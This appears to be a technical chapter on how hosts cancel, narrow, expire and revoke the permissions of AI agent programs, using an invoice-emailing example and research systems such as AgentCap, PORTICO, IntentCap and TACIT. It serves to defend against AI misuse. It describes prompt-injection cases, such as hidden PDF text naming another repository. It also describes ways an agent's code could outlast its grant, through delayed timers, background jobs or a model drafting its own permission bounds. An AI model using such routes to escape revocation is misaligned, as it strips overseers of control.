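Suppose Harlow has twenty unpaid invoices, and each call to the tool `harlow_invoice` reads one of them from a list that the host fixed for this run. The program requests all twenty together, and the host runs at most 16 calls at once, which is OpenClaw's default. The program then adds up the invoices and calls `send_summary`. While the message is being sent, the bookkeeper notices that she chose the wrong month and presses Stop.

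| Time | Event | What the host knows | Safe to run the program again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The program requests 20 invoices | 16 reads are running and 4 are waiting | Yes, since reading changes nothing |
| 0.4 s | The last read returns | All 20 reads succeeded | Yes |
| 0.5 s | The host saves `send_summary` as `executing` and contacts the mail service | The message may be on its way | No |
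| 0.6 s | The bookkeeper presses Stop | The message may or may not have gone | No |
| 0.9 s, if the service confirms | The mail service reports that it accepted the message | The message went | No, since Harlow would get two |
| 0.9 s, if the service refuses | The mail service reports that it sent nothing | The message did not go | Yes |
| 5.6 s, if no reply comes | The host stops waiting | The outcome is unknown | Not until someone has checked the mail service |

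If she had pressed Stop at 0.2 seconds, the host would have dropped any waiting reads and signalled the others, and it could have confirmed that nothing had gone to Harlow. At 0.6 seconds the queue is empty, and the only call left is the one sending the message to Harlow. The host can easily stop the guest program at that point, but doing so has no effect on the message.

The host should show the bookkeeper what the program did or may have done: "Cancelled. The program read 20 invoices. It may already have sent the summary." "Cancelled" alone would suggest that nothing happened.

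A nested call that returns an error may still have had effects. OpenClaw's *Code Mode quickstart* notes that a tool can report invalid input after it has started work. Each nested error therefore has an `effectStatus` field, which stays at `"unknown"` and never counts as permission to retry. OpenClaw doesn't rerun a failed program automatically, and it advises the model to check the actual state of the system before deciding what is left to do.

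Here the host checks the mail service's list of sent messages. If the summary is there, the host can change the record to `applied`. Its absence is weaker evidence, because the message could still be queued.

### Requests to stop and forced stops

Most cancellation is *cooperative*, meaning the running code has to detect the signal and stop itself. MCP's cancellation notice works this way. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the client sends the request's ID and, optionally, a reason. The server should then stop work, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The client gets no confirmation in any of these cases, and it should ignore a response that arrives late.

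Over a web connection, the client cancels by closing the response stream, and the Model Context Protocol requires the server to treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A failed network connection therefore has the same effect as pressing Stop.

MCP servers can also turn a long job into a *task* that the client polls. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but not to stop the work, and the task may still end as completed. The client may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the request. A host that needs an accurate record should keep the task's ID and continue polling until the status is final.

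Cancelling a write can make its outcome harder to learn. MCP's Ruby library doesn't forcibly stop a tool. The tool checks a token, and if it returns after noticing the cancellation, the library suppresses the response, according to the Model Context Protocol. If the tool has already sent an email, for example, the host never receives the reply that would have confirmed it. For a write that normally takes less than a second, it is usually better for the host to wait briefly for the reply before sending a cancellation notice.

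Cooperative cancellation doesn't work on guest programs, because JavaScript delivers a signal only when the code pauses, and a loop such as `while (true) {}` never pauses. The host has to interrupt such a program from outside, as it does to enforce a time limit. Hermes runs each script in a separate process, requests termination, and kills the process if it is still running five seconds later.

Killing a guest program is safe for the host because the program holds no credentials and no data that anyone needs afterwards. Killing a tool is riskier. If the host stops an accounting tool halfway through writing two linked entries, one may be recorded without the other. So the host should force guest programs to stop, but let tools finish or stop at a point their developers chose.

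The model's next step should also depend on why the program stopped. OpenClaw reports `aborted` when the caller cancelled the program and `timeout` when a deadline passed. The model might reasonably try a smaller piece of work after a timeout, but it should wait for instructions after an abort. Hermes makes a similar distinction, but it also interrupts a script whenever the user sends a new message. A bookkeeper who types "and copy in my manager" could therefore cut off the program between its last read and its message to Harlow.

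### Making a retry safe

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading an invoice and marking it as paid are both idempotent, but sending an email is not. OpenAI advises developers to make function calls idempotent where possible, so that a retry or replay can't repeat an unsafe effect.

The usual method is an *idempotency key*, a label that the caller attaches to a request. The receiving service records each key it has handled, and if the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without repeating the work. With a key on the summary request, the host in the timeline could safely resend it after 5.6 seconds.

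The host has to choose the key, because a guest program might generate a new one on each attempt. The choice is easy to get wrong:

- If the host uses the run's ID, a second run of the program gets a new key, and Harlow gets a second bill. The `sent` variable in `send_summary` has the same weakness, since the host creates a new one for each run.
- If the host derives the key from the arguments, the key changes when Harlow pays an invoice between the two attempts.
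- If the host uses the ID of the bookkeeper's request, every attempt at the same task shares one key, which is the right result.

If a repeated key arrives with different arguments, the service should refuse it, because it can't tell which version the user wanted.

The key has to be one of the tool's arguments, which the host fills in, because MCP's own request IDs won't work. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed the feature that let a client resume a broken response stream. It requires a client that loses its connection to send the request again under a new ID, so the server treats the two as unrelated requests.

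Some services don't accept keys. The host can still record its own key before sending, but if the reply is lost, that record shows only that the host tried. The host must then either retry and risk sending two bills, or not retry and risk leaving Harlow without one. For a bill, it is better to have a person check before retrying. A duplicate backup or status update usually does no harm.

### Rollback as compensation

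Some programs make several changes before they fail or someone cancels them. Cloudflare lets a connector's developer supply a `revert` function for each method so that the application can roll back a run. The runtime calls `revert` for each `applied` call in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a program created a folder and then put a file in it, the runtime has to remove the file first.

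Cloudflare describes this as compensation rather than a database transaction. A transaction hides its changes from everyone else until all are complete, and if one fails, the database discards them all. Compensation makes new changes to offset old ones that other people may already have seen. Suppose a program issues Harlow a credit note and then emails Harlow about it. Rollback can cancel the credit note, but Harlow still has the email. The firm could send a correction, but that message would need permission like any other.

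Several details limit what rollback achieves:

- The runtime leaves a call in place if its method has no `revert` function, and it skips connectors that are no longer available.
- If one reversal fails, the runtime continues with the others and reports the failure at the end.
- The run's status becomes `rolled_back` if at least one reversal succeeds, so the status alone doesn't mean that everything is back as it was.
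- Another person may have changed the same data in the meantime. If the accounting department has already applied the credit note to a payment, cancelling it could cause a new error.

Rollback also covers only calls marked `applied`. It skips a send that was still `executing` when the host crashed, even though that send may have reached Harlow. Someone has to find such calls separately and check each one.

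A host can offer something closer to a real transaction for data that it controls completely. OpenClaw lets programs store small values for later in the same session. It holds a program's changes until the program completes, and discards them if the program fails, times out or is cancelled. Nobody can recall an email once the mail service has delivered it, but a program can come close to a transaction by returning its messages as a list for approval, which the host can discard.

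### Timers and processes that outlive the run

The host may believe that a program has finished when part of it is still active. The last lines of a program might be:

```
setTimeout(() => tools.email_harlow("Your payment is overdue."), 60000);
text("Done.");
```

The program prints "Done." and its main code ends. If the host leaves the executor and the bridge open, the timer fires a minute later and sends the email under a grant that should have ended. The bookkeeper may have closed the window by then, in which case she can't press Stop. The record would also be confusing, because the email would appear after the entry that marks the run as complete.

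The most reliable remedy is for the host to close the bridge when the run ends, whether the program succeeded, failed or was cancelled. `handleCall` then refuses every call from that run. The host should also clear timers and discard the executor. OpenClaw creates a new JavaScript context for each program and shuts down the worker after a failure, timeout or cancellation.

An executor that is kept running between programs needs more care. Hermes keeps one Python process for each session so that later scripts can use data loaded by earlier ones. It rebinds the approvals, session and list of permitted tools for each script, so a new script doesn't inherit an old approval. Background threads from earlier scripts are harder to handle, because a bridge that identified callers only by their process would treat the threads' calls as part of the current script and apply the current grant. Giving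 each script its own connection and closing it when the script ends avoids this.

Closing the bridge doesn't stop a process that doesn't need it. If a guest program uses a shell tool to start a background job, the job runs with the shell's access and can continue after the host has closed the run's record. Nous Research limits this by letting scripts run shell commands only in the foreground. It also places each script in its own process group, so that Hermes can kill the script together with the processes it started. However, a process can leave its group. If the shell runs in a container or virtual machine made for that one run, the host can end any leftover job by destroying the whole environment.

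## Narrowing, expiring and revoking a grant

Closing the bridge removes all of a guest program's permissions at once. Hosts also need finer control, such as giving a program only some of its agent's permissions, or withdrawing one permission while the rest of the task continues.

### Three steps down to the invoice grant

*Attenuation* means deriving a weaker grant from a stronger one. If *E*(*G*) is the set of effects that a grant *G* allows, then *H* is an attenuation of *G* when *E*(*H*) ⊆ *E*(*G*), meaning that *G* allows everything *H* allows.

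A host can't list every possible effect, so it compares the fields of the old and new grants. If each grant has a resource, an effect on that resource, an expiry time and a number of uses, the new grant is an attenuation when none of these is wider than in the old one. The table starts with a broad permission to write to clients and narrows it to the sending half of the invoice grant.

| Grant | Resource | Effect | Expires | Uses |
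|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own grant | Every client's accounts department | Send any text | 31 December | Unlimited |
| Step 1: one client | Harlow's accounts department | Send any text | 31 December | Unlimited |
| Step 2: one kind of message | Harlow's accounts department | Send a summary in fixed wording | 31 December | Unlimited |
| Step 3: one run | Harlow's accounts department | Send a summary in fixed wording | 10 minutes after the run starts | 1 |

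Each row allows a subset of what the row above allows, so the last row can't allow anything the first doesn't. If the firm has already accepted the agent's own grant, it doesn't have to review that limit again for every program.

One grant is an attenuation of another only if none of its fields is broader. A grant for one message that lasts until Friday is not an attenuation of a grant for five messages that ends today, because it allows a message tomorrow.

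The host has to count each use of a derived grant against both that grant and the original. Otherwise, if the host derives two grants from the last row, each for one message, both pass the comparison but together they allow two messages.

### Revoking through an intermediary

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems*, studied the conflict between letting programs share access freely and taking it back later. The remedy that Miller and colleagues credit to Redell, an intermediary that can stop forwarding requests, takes only a few lines of JavaScript:

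```
function revocable(tool) {
  let live = true;
  return {
    use: (...args) => {
      if (!live) throw new Error("The host has withdrawn this tool");
      return tool(...args);
    },
    revoke: () => { live = false; }
  };
}
```

The host puts `use` in the catalog and keeps `revoke` for itself. Once the host calls `revoke`, every copy of `use` stops working, and so does any narrower tool built on it. The host doesn't have to find the copies or rely on the guest program to cooperate. With Deno's `revoke`, the running program has to make the call itself. Expiry works the same way as the host's `revoke`, except that `use` checks the clock instead of `live`.

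Revocation affects only future calls. It can't erase invoices the program has already read. The host may revoke a tool while a call is waiting for approval, so, as with cancellation, it should check the grant again immediately before the tool runs. If a ten-minute grant expires while the bookkeeper is at lunch, her approval should not revive it unless policy allows this.

### Adding conditions to a credential

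An intermediary requires every call to pass through it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a credential for cloud services that suits cases involving several organisations. Whoever holds a macaroon can narrow it by adding conditions, called *caveats*, such as "only Harlow's invoices" or "only before 10:00".

The method uses a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short value that only someone with the right key can compute from a text. With a secret key *K* and an identifier, the accounting service and later holders build a chain:

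```
s0 = MAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = MAC(s0, "client = harlow")
s2 = MAC(s1, "time < 10:00")
```

The service issues the identifier with `s0`. To add a caveat, a holder computes a new code from it, using the current code as the key, then passes on the caveats and only the newest code. When someone presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from *K*, checks that the last code matches the one presented, and checks that every caveat holds.

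A recipient who has `s2` can add a third caveat but has no practical way to recover `s1` and remove the second. Each caveat can only reduce the set of requests that succeed, so the construction guarantees attenuation.

But a macaroon is still data, so the host should keep it on its own side of the bridge, like any other token. Revoking a copy before it expires is also harder than revoking access through an intermediary, because the service has to keep a list of cancelled credentials or rely on a short expiry.

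### Signed capabilities at a gateway

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies signed credentials to individual tool calls. For each call the model proposes, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token. A separate gateway then checks the token, including whether it has been revoked, before the call reaches the tool. Each token names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and has an expiry time and a limited number of uses.

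In Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, a token for a transfer works once and expires after 30 seconds. The agent must already have permission to read the balance. The recipient also needs support from trusted text, such as the user's request, so AgentCap refuses a recipient that appears only in a transaction note. The model states its purpose for the call, and Suresh and Gao use that statement only to stop the agent from reusing a token for a different purpose, not as evidence of good behaviour.

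An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. The new token must have the same action and resource as the original, with no more uses, no later expiry, and fewer further delegations available. Delegation can therefore perform step 3 in the invoice table but not steps 1 and 2, which change the resource and the effect. Those steps require narrower entries in the policy itself.

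AgentCap also revokes tokens automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent after every refused or abnormal call. By default, the agent loses write access after two such calls in a row and all access after three. This could be too strict for guest programs, because a bug inside a loop can produce three refusals in a fraction of a second. A host could count those refusals as one.

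Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. They separately measured how much AgentCap lowered task success, using 97 and 51 tasks without attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss of task success without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
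| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The reduction in attacks is large. The losses are three to seven tasks each, and the researchers ran each test only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between rows. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only at the text of the model's answer, and a check on tool calls can't stop those. The others used an argument the policy didn't protect or a field it hadn't labelled as untrusted.

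AgentCap also did better than Progent, an earlier system, on the same AgentDojo cases. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.35 percent of tasks without attacks and 74.88 percent under attack, compared with 68.04 and 59.64 percent for Progent. But the comparison partly reflects who wrote the policies. In Progent the model writes the policy while it works, whereas Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, though they froze the policies before testing and included no rules against particular attacks.

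### Ending a permission partway through a task

A grant that expires when the task ends can still last too long, because a coding agent may need a file for only ten minutes of an afternoon's work. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a monitor called PORTICO that removes a permission when the reason for it no longer applies.

In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file, `api.py`, into another, `serialization.py`. A written contract lets it use `api.py`, the related test file and the test command from the start. The contract lists `serialization.py` as a file the agent may request, and forbids it to read a file of packaging notes. The temporary permission works like this:

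1. The agent requests `serialization.py`. PORTICO finds the matching rule and creates handles for reading and writing the file, which the model can use from its next turn.
2. The agent edits the file through these handles.
3. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handles.
4. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

Each handle refers to an entry that PORTICO keeps for one period of permission, so a saved copy stops working when that period ends. Only trusted events, such as a test that PORTICO launched itself or a decision by a logged-in person, can end or renew the period. If the model writes that it has finished a subgoal, PORTICO records the claim but doesn't act on it.

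Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issues the same permissions at the same moments but never revokes them. In ten runs, both versions completed the task. When the agent then tried to reuse the temporary permission, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, a live model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old permission for a file write, a git change or a network request. PORTICO allowed none of these, and the version without revocation allowed all six.

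These results were nearly inevitable, since revocation was the only difference between the two versions. They confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works but don't estimate how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice.

The results on task completion are more informative. In a set of 185 coding runs, PORTICO completed 161, while an agent with a fixed list of permitted tools completed 180. An agent that could not request anything beyond its starting permissions completed only 21 percent. In a separate set of 42 combinations of task and model on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31, and a version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no trusted way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't request it again.

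PORTICO recorded no forbidden effects in the main tests. However, those tests used the same contracts to set the rules and score the results, so an error in a contract wouldn't have counted as a violation. The tests of old permissions used separate answer files that PORTICO never read.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether hiding unavailable actions from the model reduces forbidden requests. In one set of tasks, there were 67 forbidden requests with those actions hidden and 84 with them shown, but in another there were 48 with them hidden and 39 with them shown. No forbidden action ran in either set, so the protection came from the check at execution.

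PORTICO issues new handles between the model's turns, which is too slow for a guest program that makes twenty calls within one turn. The simplest way to get a similar effect is to split the task into several programs. For example, the first program could read the invoices and return the total, and a second program with no access to the invoices could send the summary.

### Leases that a model drafts

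Whoever writes a PORTICO contract must foresee which permissions a task may require. A model could help by reading the request and proposing a narrow grant. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes such a system, IntentCap. A model proposes short-lived grants, called *leases*, and a deterministic checker accepts or rejects each one.

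The checker accepts each part of a lease only from a particular source. The goal and permitted destinations come from the user's request, the procedure from workflow instructions, a tool's interface from its definition, and data from earlier results.

In the paper's example, a user selects two PDF files and asks an agent to extract the tables and open one issue in the repository `org/proj`. Hidden text in one of the PDFs names a different repository. The checker accepts a lease only if the name in its repository field is copied from the user's request, so it rejects a lease for the attacker's repository. The PDF text can still appear in the body of the issue, which is only data.

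For the invoice task, the bookkeeper could supply the destination by choosing Harlow from a list of clients. If she pasted an old email into her request instead, the checker would have to determine whether an address in it was hers to authorise. The prototype doesn't let text of uncertain origin fill fields that carry authority. This rule is safe, but it would sometimes block what she wanted.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe action. In a separate test, it covered all 3,813 harmless actions. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source instead of separating them, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have rejected (94 percent).

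But a replay doesn't show whether an agent can finish its work when the checker refuses a lease, or how an attacker would adapt. The researchers call the evaluation preliminary and leave live attacks, speed and deliberate attempts to confuse the source labels for future work.

### Has the model minted authority?

It may seem that a model that writes its own lease is giving itself permission. Whether it has minted authority depends on four premises:

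1. Someone entitled to do so sets an upper bound, and neither the model nor anything it reads can change that bound.
2. Code outside the model accepts a lease only if it lies within the bound.
3. All the accepted leases together also stay within the bound.
4. Every effect requires an accepted lease.

If all four hold, the model has only selected from authority that someone had already provided, and no wording in a lease can give it more. PORTICO gives its model a similar role, since a request can select a rule from the contract but can't add one.

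The first premise is the easiest to break. If a host asks the model which permissions a task needs and uses the answer as the bound, a strict checker can compare every lease with that bound and still allow any permission the model listed. The model has then granted itself authority, because nobody entitled to grant it made the decision. The same problem arises if the host copies the bound from an email that the model found.

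The third premise requires the checker to keep a record of earlier leases. If the bound allows one message to Harlow and the model drafts a hundred leases for one message each, every lease would pass if checked alone. IntentCap's checker therefore updates its record each time the agent uses a lease.

A host should judge the risk by the bound, because a manipulated model may propose the widest lease the checker will accept. A lease for Harlow alone still limits the damage from an honest mistake. But if the bound covers every client and the model can draft another lease after reading a hostile email, the email may cause it to access any client's records.

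### Checking the program before it runs

The systems above check calls while an agent works. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that checks the whole program before any of it runs. The model writes in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can record in a value's type which capabilities that value uses. The compiler rejects any program that breaks the rules.

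This can limit how long a capability lasts. In the following program, `fs` gives access to one folder and is valid only inside the braces:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/clients/harlow") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("ledger.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The code inside the braces returns a function that would read the ledger afterwards. That function's type records its use of `fs`, and a result that depends on `fs` can't leave the braces, so the compiler rejects the program. In JavaScript, a host would discover the equivalent mistake only when the late call reached a closed bridge.

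The program chooses the folder in this call, so the host still needs to limit which folders the program may request. TACIT checks file paths at run time because the compiler can't determine every path in advance.

Types can also control what a program does with secret data. TACIT wraps a secret file in a type called `Classified`, and a program can process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities. Such a function can add up amounts but can't write a file or contact a server. The result stays wrapped. If the program prints it, the user sees the value but the model receives only a placeholder.

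A program could therefore add up a secret ledger without the model ever reading it. For the program to send the total to Harlow, the host would have to supply a trusted function that is allowed to unwrap the number and send it to that one address.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials on each of two models, combining ordinary tasks with hostile instructions and direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, neither model's output contained a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked no secrets in 98.5 percent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 leaked none in 91.6 percent. The gap was widest for the 11 malicious requests, where MiniMax leaked no secrets in only three. The researchers built this test around the kind of leak that their types prevent, so it is weaker evidence about other attacks.

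They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo's four standard sets of tasks and compared it with CaMeL's published results for the same two models. They describe task success as comparable, but it differed widely on some sets. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.86 percent of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.29 percent of the travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4 percent. Each system recorded one successful attack across all the sets. The researchers attribute the one against TACIT to the scoring, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel.

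TACIT doesn't check that a program's answer is correct, and a program could still leak a little information through how long it takes to run. TACIT's guarantees, like Deno's, also don't cover outside commands that the program starts.

### What outlasts a run

A paused program, a saved result or a stored note can remain after the host narrows a grant. If any of them still allows what the old grant allowed, narrowing the grant has little effect.

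OpenClaw doesn't let one session resume a program paused in another. It also ends a paused program and its pending calls if someone cancels the parent run or the host closes its catalog. After a restart, OpenClaw can rebuild an interrupted turn from the saved conversation, but it then allows only tools known to be safe to repeat, which excludes any tool that writes.

Programs can also save large results for later programs to load. OpenClaw clears these saved results whenever the host restricts or replaces the catalog. Otherwise, if the host withdrew `list_invoices` after a program had read and saved the wrong client's ledger, the next program could still load it. A program that started before the change can't switch to the new storage area or keep using its old references.

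A saved reference retrieves a copy of some data but is "never execution authority", according to OpenClaw's documentation. Loading Harlow's invoices doesn't restore the right to call the tool that fetched them. TACIT also separates data from the right to act, so access to a folder ends with its block, but a secret value can persist into the next turn, still in its wrapper.

OpenClaw's session store needs more caution because its values survive a restart. OpenClaw marks values that came from the network, so a later program's output still carries a warning about untrusted content. The mark doesn't show who may read the data now. A host that stores client data this way should also record which permission produced each value, so that it can delete the value when it withdraws the permission.

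### What narrower grants cost

The studies tested different tasks and models, so their results can't be used to rank the systems. Each row below compares task success with and without a restriction on the same tasks.

| System | Compared with | Tasks | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | A fixed list of tools | 185 coding runs | −10.3 points |
| PORTICO | A version without revocation | 42 combinations of task and model | −26.2 points |
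| AgentCap | The same agent without it | 97 AgentDojo tasks | −3.1 points with GPT-4o, −7.2 with GPT-5.4 |
| TACIT | Ordinary tool calls | Simulated customer service, three models | +0.8 to +3.7 points |
| TACIT | Ordinary tool calls | 300 software repairs, one model | −1.7 points |

Odersky and colleagues attribute TACIT's gains to clearer data formats and compiler error messages, so the gains may have little to do with security. PORTICO's larger loss shows the risk of ending permissions too readily. If an agent can't ask again after a refusal, users may widen every grant. A host can avoid this by letting a person or a trusted event renew the permission.

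The checks add little delay. Every AgentCap check that Suresh and Gao timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds. TACIT's compiler usually takes under a second, and in the customer-service tests between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of programs needed at least one more attempt. PORTICO adds a model turn each time it issues a permission, which is probably the longest delay of the three.

Someone also has to write the policy. TACIT needs about 1,000 lines of shared code, and the two customer-service domains each needed a few hundred more. PORTICO needs a contract for every task, although Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered all 70 tasks in one collection. The study didn't measure how long a contract takes to write or whether two people would write the same one.

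Policies can also contradict themselves. Suresh and Gao wrote a program that analyses a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with only eight capabilities, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. People notice an error like this because the system refuses valid requests, but a rule that is too broad causes no errors during normal work. A host should therefore test its policy with requests that ought to fail.

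For the invoice program, a developer can write the upper bound once, because every billing run has the same form. The bookkeeper then chooses the client, which is the only part that changes. The grant can expire when the run ends, and if the program fails before sending anything, she can restart it with a new grant.
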